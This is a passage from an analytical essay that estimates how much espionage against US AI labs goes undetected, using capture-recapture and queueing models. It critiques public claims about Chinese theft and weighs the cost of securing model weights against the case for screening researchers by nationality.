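| 0.39 | 0.78 | 19 | 2 thefts, by more than a million to 1 |
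| 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 thefts, by about 5 to 1 |
| 0.067 | 0.13 | 3.4 | Neither |
| 0.036 | 0.07 | 1.8 | 50 thefts, by about 4 to 1 |
| 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 50 thefts, by about 22 to 1 |

Two readers might both start out thinking that the theories are equally likely, but one believes that *p* is 0.1 and the other that it is 0.036. After learning about Ding's case, the first would give the advocate a 17 percent chance of being right, while the second would give her 82 percent. Their answers differ only because they disagree about how many similar cases would have stayed hidden.

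The skeptic and the advocate therefore disagree mostly about *p*. Each should say what share of thefts would have become public by now, and why. More detail about Ding's conduct won't settle the disagreement, and neither will pointing out that there is only one conviction.

With one case, the ratio can't exceed 25, however small *p* is. A reader who initially thought 50 thefts a thousand times less likely than two should therefore still favor two. With a second case, the ratio becomes 625 × *e*^(−48*p*), and the crossing point doubles to about 0.134. With no cases, the ratio is *e*^(−48*p*), which always favors two thefts.

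### Estimating from the overlap of two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate a hidden total without knowing *p* in advance. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning could work for thefts. Suppose an audit of the labs' own logs finds ten thefts, an intelligence service separately learns of eight from its sources abroad, and four thefts appear on both lists. The audit found four of the intelligence service's eight, so it seems to catch about half of all thefts. The estimated total is

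(10 × 8) ÷ 4 = 20

The two lists together contain 14 different thefts (10 + 8 − 4), so about six remain hidden.

The estimate is sound only if being on one list doesn't change a theft's chance of being on the other. Press reports and indictments fail this test badly, because reporters write about indictments. Suppose that there have been 50 thefts. Prosecutors charge two, newspapers cover both, and reporters find three more on their own. The indictment list has two thefts, the press list has five, and both of the charged thefts are on both lists:

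(2 × 5) ÷ 2 = 5

The formula estimates five thefts and misses the other 45 because the overlap came from reporters reading court papers, not from two thorough searches finding the same thefts.

The estimate can also be too high, because a theft that leads to a civil suit may be less likely to appear on the criminal list. On the middle and loose lists of AI cases, neither of the two criminal cases since 2023 overlaps with the civil suits by xAI and Meta, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

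Venona and Bentley's confession come closer to being two independent lists. She named people from memory, the codebreakers worked from intercepted cables, and the cables confirmed much of what she had said. This suggests that her knowledge of her own networks was fairly complete, but we can infer little from it about networks that neither she nor the readable cables covered. The FBI also searched its files to match names with cover names, so the people she had named were probably easier to identify.

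Even two independent lists can miss the same thefts. If professional spies leave no logs and foreign sources don't know about them, their thefts will appear on neither list, and a large overlap among careless thieves will make the total look smaller than it is. For a useful estimate of espionage against AI labs, both lists would need to be able to detect professional spies, each by a different method.

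### Borrowing a model from counterterrorism

Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, has estimated the number of hidden terrorist plots from how busy investigators are. In *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010), he adapts queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In his model, plots are the customers waiting for service, and undercover agents are the staff who serve them. An agent working to stop a known plot isn't free to find a new one.

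A simplified version with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose ten investigators look for thefts from AI labs. Eight are busy with one known theft each, and each case takes a year, so they finish eight cases a year. If eight are always busy, the two free investigators must also be finding eight new thefts a year. Suppose each free investigator finds a tenth of the hidden thefts in a year. Then

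hidden thefts × 2 × 0.1 = 8

hidden thefts = 40

If nine investigators are always busy, the one who is free must be finding nine thefts a year, which implies 90 hidden thefts (9 ÷ 0.1). Completed cases have risen only from eight to nine, while hidden thefts have more than doubled. Arrest totals can therefore be a poor guide to the number of thefts when investigators are overstretched.

The longer thefts last, the more are in progress at any time. Kaplan (2012) starts from the same point about terror plots in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*. If five people a year start stealing from AI labs and each continues for one year, about as long as Ding's main uploads lasted, then five thefts are in progress on an average day. If each continues for ten years, as a well-placed spy might, there are 50. These figures count only thefts in progress, whereas *N* also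 includes thefts that ended years ago.

Kaplan's approach is harder to apply to espionage because a successful theft may never be discovered. Terrorist plots usually become known if nobody stops them, so researchers can count attacks as well as arrests and use both to check how many plots the authorities miss. The model also requires figures for how busy the FBI's specialists in AI theft are, which the bureau doesn't publish, and for how quickly an available investigator finds a hidden theft. That last figure is as uncertain as *p*. If it were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the estimate of hidden thefts would rise from 40 to 200.

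### What would narrow the range most

The highest of the three illustrative estimates is 130 times the lowest. The detection rate, which varies ninefold from 0.1 to 0.9, accounts for more of this spread than any other input. The table shows how much of the spread would remain if researchers measured one input exactly but still had to guess the other three.

| Input measured exactly | Highest estimate ÷ lowest |
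|---|---|
| None | 130 |
| Publicity by now | 72 |
| Report to the FBI | 49 |
| Charge | 43 |
| Detection | 14 |

Detection is also the input that labs can best measure themselves, by staging thefts of harmless files. If security staff noticed 40 of 100 staged thefts, the detection rate would be roughly 30 to 50 percent. The highest estimate would then be about 24 times the lowest. That rate would apply only to the methods the testers used, so labs would have to test photographing screens and stealing passwords as well as bulk downloads.

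An audit of old logs could be even more useful, because it would find real thefts without waiting for a report, a charge or a news story. Suppose that 3,000 people have left the main labs, and auditors search the records of 1,000 chosen at random. If ten had secretly copied valuable files, the best estimate for all 3,000 would be 30 thefts, with a 95 percent range of about 14 to 55. That range is far narrower than any the public cases can give. A random audit would take the kind of search that exposed Ding and apply it to people nobody suspects. It would still miss employees who never left and anyone who memorized secrets instead of copying files.

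## Judging what advocates and skeptics claim

No lab appears to have published an audit of that kind, so people who argue about espionage in public rely on weaker evidence. Most of their claims use one of five inferences:

- China has the motive and the means to steal from AI labs, so it does.
- One theft has come to light, so there must be many.
- Courts have convicted almost nobody, so theft is rare.
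- The FBI has thousands of China cases, so many must involve AI labs.
- Chinese companies have caught up quickly, so they must have stolen something.

Any of these can be sound if certain other facts hold, but the people who use them seldom supply those facts.

### Motive and means

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the boldest claim in early March 2024, when he wrote that his "own assumption" was that all American AI labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". He offered no evidence of a theft and argued only that it would be easy, for instance by bribing cleaners to plug devices into laptops. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, explains that Andreessen was quarreling with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, over whether labs should keep their research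 secret. Andreessen said that OpenAI must be nationalized, then clarified that he didn't want that and was mocking the case for secrecy.

Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with the later distillation campaigns, in which Chinese companies collected millions of Claude's answers through fake accounts. A company that received all of Anthropic's research and code every night would have had little reason to do this. The campaigns are therefore evidence that Chinese developers did not have everything. Spies could still be working in the labs, though, because Chinese intelligence might not share what it steals with Chinese companies.

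In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner quoted Andreessen at length and wrote that the labs were handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He released the series on June 4, 2024, according to Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). Most of Aschenbrenner's evidence is about what governments have done elsewhere, such as breaking into an isolated nuclear weapons program and taking 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He also wrote that thousands of people at the labs knew the most important secrets, with basically no background checks. This is a strong argument that a determined government could steal the labs' secrets.

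He thought China's leaders probably had not yet grasped the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and so were not yet trying their hardest. Lohn told the congressional commission in April 2026 that China's motives to steal AI had been limited until recently and were still mixed. Beijing blocks American models and restricts purchases of American chips, partly because it fears depending on them. Chinese developers compete more on price and reach than on having the best model.

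Lohn also explained why the motive was growing. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that was very good at finding software flaws, but had not released it, so China could learn the model's capabilities only by stealing it. The company also had a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws, which any hacker would want. Motive is therefore stronger evidence of espionage in 2026 than in 2023, and an estimate covering both years shouldn't assume that China tried equally hard throughout.

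Aschenbrenner also predicted that "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Nobody has publicly shown that this happened, but a leaked idea leaves little trace, so his critics can't show that he was wrong either. He could have made the prediction much more useful by stating what evidence would settle it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more careful in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said he was sure that people were trying to steal "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and added that they "may be" succeeding, according to Mezha's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. This fits the evidence better than Andreessen's claim because it separates attempts from successes. But Amodei was asking for government help, so he had a reason to sound worried.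 Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, suggests that alarming announcements help sell AI. However, she was writing about hackers who used Claude to attack other organizations, and it is much less flattering for a company to admit that spies may have its own secrets.

The witnesses at the House Intelligence Committee's July 2026 hearing also argued mostly from motive and means. According to Defense One, H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to President Trump, said that counterintelligence had fallen far behind while the country concentrated on terrorism. He may well be right, but we can't work out how many spies succeeded just from knowing that counterintelligence is weak.

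To estimate the number of thefts from attackers' motive and means, we also need to know how often they try and how often they succeed. If labs recorded 100 serious attempts a year, and professional testers using the same methods succeeded five percent of the time, that would imply about five thefts a year. Little information about attempts is public. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a Chinese group called SweetSpecter had sent its employees emails designed to infect their computers, and said that its filters had kept the emails out of work accounts. This is good evidence of targeting, but the attempt apparently failed, so a count of attempts alone can't tell us how many thefts occurred.

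### From one case to many

Aschenbrenner called Linwei Ding's theft from Google "probably just the tip of the iceberg". Insiders suspect the same, according to Mahmood (2026), *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a research group aligned with President Trump. Mahmood wrote in April 2026 that espionage campaigns against the AI industry were "no doubt underway" and that at least one had already come to light.

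The best argument for this view is that Google discovered Ding's main theft only after he appeared in public as the head of another company, so a quieter thief could easily have escaped. If the probability that a theft leads to charges is low, as it might well be, one known case does imply many thefts, but of a similar kind. An engineer copying files to found a company is good evidence that other would-be founders have done the same, and much weaker evidence that Chinese intelligence has agents in the labs.

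Mahmood avoids this difficulty by wrongly stating that the jury convicted Ding "for collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers". Neither crime in the verdict the Justice Department announced requires an intelligence officer to be involved, and the prosecutors' case was about Ding's business plans and his approaches to Chinese state bodies.

Mahmood has a better example from aviation. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, spent about five years recruiting people inside aviation companies to obtain engine designs, and a federal jury convicted him in 2021. His case shows that Chinese intelligence runs the kind of campaign that Mahmood fears, but there is no public case of one inside an AI lab.

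David Feith of the Hudson Institute also cited Ding's case in his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He wrote that a jury had convicted Ding of economic espionage in January and that the case should serve as a warning. The published testimony has no date, so a reader might assume he wrote it before the judge overturned the espionage convictions.

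Feith in fact testified 13 days after the judge's August 20 ruling, and one day after the judge sentenced Ding. A notice from Legis1, a service that follows Congress, set the hearing for September 2. The chairman's opening statement, published by the House Intelligence Committee, supports that date. It names Feith as a witness and mentions that the committee had released a report on the 9/11 Commission that week. *Gottheimer, Co-Chair of the Bipartisan Intelligence Committee 9/11 Review Task Force* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, dates that release to August 31.

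His statement was literally true, since the jury did convict Ding in January, but it left out the ruling. He may have drafted the testimony earlier, though not before July 22, because he describes a power disturbance that happened that day. The omission matters to anyone who cites the testimony as evidence of spying for China's government. It doesn't affect his advice on controlling access and watching for unusual activity, which depends only on the theft convictions that the judge upheld. Mahmood wrote his brief four months before the ruling, so he could not have mentioned it.

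Feith also asked the committee to imagine a crisis over Taiwan in which China used "a frontier model stolen from a compromised American AI lab". He said that pieces of each of his scenarios had already happened. The theft of a frontier model is not publicly known to be one of those pieces, since Ding took no model weights and distilling a model doesn't require access to its weights.

These writers also borrow from one another, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. Aschenbrenner quotes Andreessen, and Mahmood quotes Aschenbrenner on the thousands of people with access. Mahmood also repeats a joke that Gladstone AI heard from lab employees. Gladstone's *America's Superintelligence Project*, which calls the labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", cites Aschenbrenner's essay as an influence on the debate. Together, the four provide only two sources with inside knowledge: Aschenbrenner,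 who worked at OpenAI, and the people Gladstone interviewed.

### From few convictions to few thefts

The most careful count on the skeptical side comes from Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization that favors more immigration. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), he collected people the authorities had identified, mainly through convictions, as spying or committing related crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2019. He sorted them by birthplace and victim and compared their numbers with the population.

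He found 1,485 people, of whom 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 were of unknown origin. Companies were the victims in about 16 percent of the cases, or roughly 240 people, which is about eight a year across all industries. In a given year, the chance that a native-born American spied and was caught was about one in 13 million.

These numbers give only a minimum for espionage. Convictions belong in *C*, the number of charged thefts, and Nowrasteh's method doesn't estimate the thefts that were never charged. If the authorities identify only four percent of commercial spies, his 240 would imply about 6,000 in total. His rates cover only spies who were caught, so readers are mistaken when they treat them as rates for all spies.

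His strongest point still holds after the correction. Even if the true number of foreign-born spies were 25 times what he found, it would have been only about 740 a year among more than 30 million immigrants, or fewer than one in 40,000. A policy of excluding immigrants to stop spies would therefore affect a very large number of innocent people.

The best reply is that an intelligence service has no use for most immigrants or most native-born Americans, but would care a great deal about the few thousand people who can access a frontier lab's secrets. The rate among those people could be high even if the national rate is tiny.

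An absence of cases is stronger evidence that model weights haven't been stolen than that ideas haven't, because weights are harder to take unnoticed. The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte or more, so a lab that limits how much data leaves its servers has a reasonable chance of noticing someone copying them. If a lab had caught 95 of 100 staged attempts to copy its weights, the lack of any known theft would be strong evidence that none had happened. It would still be very weak evidence that no ideas had been stolen, because the same lab would probably not notice an employee describing one in conversation.

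Civil liberties and Asian American groups often appear on the skeptical side of this debate, but most don't argue that theft is rare. At the June 2026 hearing, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the China Initiative "awful" and said it had harassed Chinese American scientists. He also said it was "undisputed" that China had stolen intellectual property (transcript, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States*, 2026). The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said he agreed with separating the threat from the treatment of Chinese Americans.

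These groups' best evidence is the failed prosecutions and the weaker charges against people with Asian names that Kim found. That evidence concerns whom the government accuses, so it gives a reason to distrust the public record as a guide to who steals. But it doesn't show that few people steal, because investigators can accuse innocent people and also miss guilty ones.

### From large totals to AI labs

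Bill Essayli, a senior federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, called Chinese espionage "extremely pervasive" in October 2026, but none of the examples he gave involves stealing from an AI lab. They were a woman accused of watching a relative of Taiwan's president, a man accused of selling more than $300 million worth of AI chips to China, and a local mayor who had secretly worked for Beijing, according to ChinaTechNews' *DOJ prosecutor says Chinese espionage is 'extremely pervasive' in US* (2026), a repost of a Fox News story.

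David Shedd, the former intelligence official, gave an even broader total at the June hearing: about $600 billion a year for China's theft. That matches the top of a range that a private group, the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, published in 2017. The range started at $225 billion and included counterfeit goods and pirated software as well as trade secrets. It also covered the whole economy and was published before the labs' secrets had much commercial value.

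Shedd repeated a line that he credited to former attorney general Eric Holder. It divides the companies affected by Chinese trade secret theft into those that know they have been compromised and those that don't. Any victim of any crime either knows about it or doesn't, so the line would be true however many victims there were. Listeners may take it to mean that every company is a victim, but Shedd's wording covers only the companies that the theft affects.

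Other numbers have even less to do with theft. Legis1 (2026) noted in its preview of a July 2026 House Intelligence Committee hearing that the FBI's counterintelligence news page tracks more than 820 items. That is a count of published items, which could grow without any increase in theft if the FBI assigned more staff to publicity.

A large total of investigations can support a claim about AI labs if someone knows what share of them involve labs. The FBI could supply that share without naming anyone. Suppose its inspectors drew 200 of about 2,000 open China investigations at random and found that four involved AI companies. The best estimate for the whole caseload would be 40, with a 95 percent range of roughly 11 to 100. The inspectors would then have to determine how many of the 40 involved a real theft. Officials who cite the caseload to argue that labs are under attack could ask the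 bureau for this figure, which would support their argument far more than another total would.

### From fast progress to theft

Mahmood's most interesting argument is about why the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a fairly steady few months since early 2025. He thinks distillation of each new American model explains this better than independent research does, because China lacks the chips and the concentration of talent to keep up alone. He suggests that without distillation the American lead might be far longer than seven months.

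Distillation is part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one that used a model from its most capable classes.

But we would also expect a steady lag if the followers were simply competent. Each American release shows rivals what is possible and usually gives them some idea of how to do it. Andreessen himself said on his firm's podcast, The a16z Show, apparently in January 2026, that once somebody proves a capability "it seems to not be that hard" for others to catch up, even with far fewer resources. That fits awkwardly with his assumption about nightly downloads, which would have made catching up unsurprising. American companies have also caught up with one another quickly. xAI, founded in 2023, had a model close to the best within about two years.

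There is good evidence that China's own researchers deserve much of the credit. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found that more than half of the people behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. DeepSeek has also published many of its methods in enough detail for others to use them. Lohn, who takes the threat of theft seriously, told the commission that Chinese systems were "impressively capable" regardless of how much they owed to theft. The best reply is that evidence of original work doesn't rule out distillation, since a company might invent a cheaper way to train a model and still use Claude's answers as training data.

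Mahmood's two explanations for Chinese progress, distillation and espionage, also compete with each other, because if distillation accounts for the steady lag, there is less left for espionage to explain. Companies can distill a model only once they have access to it, which would put them a few months behind, whereas a company that had stolen the weights could match the American model almost at once. The lag is therefore some evidence that Chinese companies do not regularly receive stolen weights, though they might be hiding the weights or lack the chips to run them widely.

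To show that fast progress came from theft, an investigator would need specific evidence, such as a Chinese model that uses an American lab's unpublished method in a form the model's developers were unlikely to invent on their own. Mahmood points out that a DeepSeek model often identified itself as ChatGPT, and treats this as a sign of distillation. It could be, but many of ChatGPT's answers are posted online, and any model trained on web pages may learn to identify itself the same way. DeepSeek gave roughly that explanation to reviewers at the journal *Nature* in 2025. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the explanation could still be correct.

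### What protection is worth if theft is rare

A lab doesn't have to settle any of these arguments before deciding to protect its weights. People buy fire insurance for houses that will probably never burn down, because a fire would ruin them. The same reasoning uses expected loss:

expected loss per year = chance of a theft in a year × loss if it happens

Suppose there is a two percent chance each year that somebody steals a lab's best model, and that better security would cut this to 0.5 percent at a cost of $50 million a year. Mahmood cites an estimate that the largest training runs in 2024 cost up to $400 million, which is a crude figure for the lab's own loss from a theft. The loss to everyone, including harm from criminals or a hostile army using the model, might be $20 billion. All of these numbers except the training cost are invented.

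| Whose loss | Loss from one theft | Expected yearly loss now | With better security | Saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's | $400 million | $8 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Everyone's | $20 billion | $400 million | $100 million | $300 million |

Better security saves the public six times what it costs. It would still cover its cost if the chance of a theft were only 0.33% a year, or about one theft every 300 years (0.75 × 0.0033 × $20 billion ≈ $50 million). So someone who thinks theft is very rare can still favor strong protection.

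But the lab would spend $50 million to save $6 million. Mahmood makes this point when he writes that companies don't bear the full cost of a theft. It is the best argument for requiring security or helping to pay for it. Lohn recommends mandatory standards for the largest developers, which can afford them.

The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If a theft cost the public $2 billion instead of $20 billion, the same security would save only $30 million a year and would not be worth the money. Skeptics of expensive security would therefore do better to dispute the size of the harm than the number of convictions.

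Some AI safety groups already make a case for stronger security that doesn't depend on theft being common. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force described a group of about 40 people who want American labs to have the option of "security level 5" within three years. RAND proposed that level as protection against the most capable governments. Such defenses take years to build, so a lab that waited for proof of a theft would have them too late.

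Research ideas are harder than model weights to protect without slowing research too much. A lab can keep its weights on a few closely guarded machines, but its researchers have to discuss ideas in order to work. Aschenbrenner accepts that security might slow research by 10 percent, and argues that keeping 90 percent of America's edge is better than keeping none. This assumes that spies would otherwise take everything, but the security could be worthwhile even if they took much less. If it stopped all theft, it would be worth it whenever theft would otherwise remove more than 10 percent of the edge. If it stopped only half, the threshold would be about 18 percent. Theft of ideas would therefore still have to be substantial to justify the security, whereas preventing a single theft of weights could justify years of spending.

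The arithmetic also leaves out possible political harms. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that treating AI as a matter of national security makes a dangerous race more likely. That is a reason for governments to be careful about how they present the threat, but it doesn't affect whether a lab should secure its weights.

### Why this doesn't justify suspicion by nationality

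A 2022 estimate found that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions have Chinese undergraduate degrees. Mahmood considers them likely Chinese nationals and calls unvetted foreign staff a tremendous threat. Khanna used the same percentage at the June hearing to argue that Silicon Valley would not exist without researchers of Chinese origin. A podcast summary from Andreessen's firm, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), concludes that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that "keeping secrets was always a delusion". The percentage measures where researchers studied, so it can't show how many of them steal.

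Mahmood's best argument is that Beijing can pressure its citizens abroad, for example through relatives in China, in ways it can't pressure most other people. Suppose he is right and researchers educated in China are three times as likely as others to steal from a lab. In a lab of 1,000 researchers, 380 have Chinese degrees and 620 don't. If three in 1,000 of the first group and one in 1,000 of the second steal, the lab should expect about 1.1 thieves among the 380 and 0.6 among the 620.

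Excluding everyone with a Chinese degree would remove about 65 percent of the expected thieves inside the lab, but also 38 percent of the researchers, a far greater loss than the ten percent slowdown Aschenbrenner was willing to accept. The lab would lose about 332 honest people for each thief it kept out. The other thieves would remain, and the exclusion would do nothing to stop hackers.

The lab can take two measures that don't require anyone to guess at a colleague's loyalty. It can require two people to approve any copy of the weights, a rule that applies to all 1,000 researchers and can stop a thief from any country as well as an intruder with a stolen password. It can also investigate particular conduct, such as a hidden job at a rival or a large unexplained download, whoever is responsible. Such an investigation could have exposed Ding's theft much sooner.

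Suspicion can also drive researchers to take their knowledge abroad. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of communist sympathies. They restricted his movements for five years and then let him go to China, where he led its missile development. Lohn warns that American policies that repel foreign researchers have already helped China recruit them. Along with mandatory security standards, he recommends making it easier for foreign researchers to come to the United States and stay.
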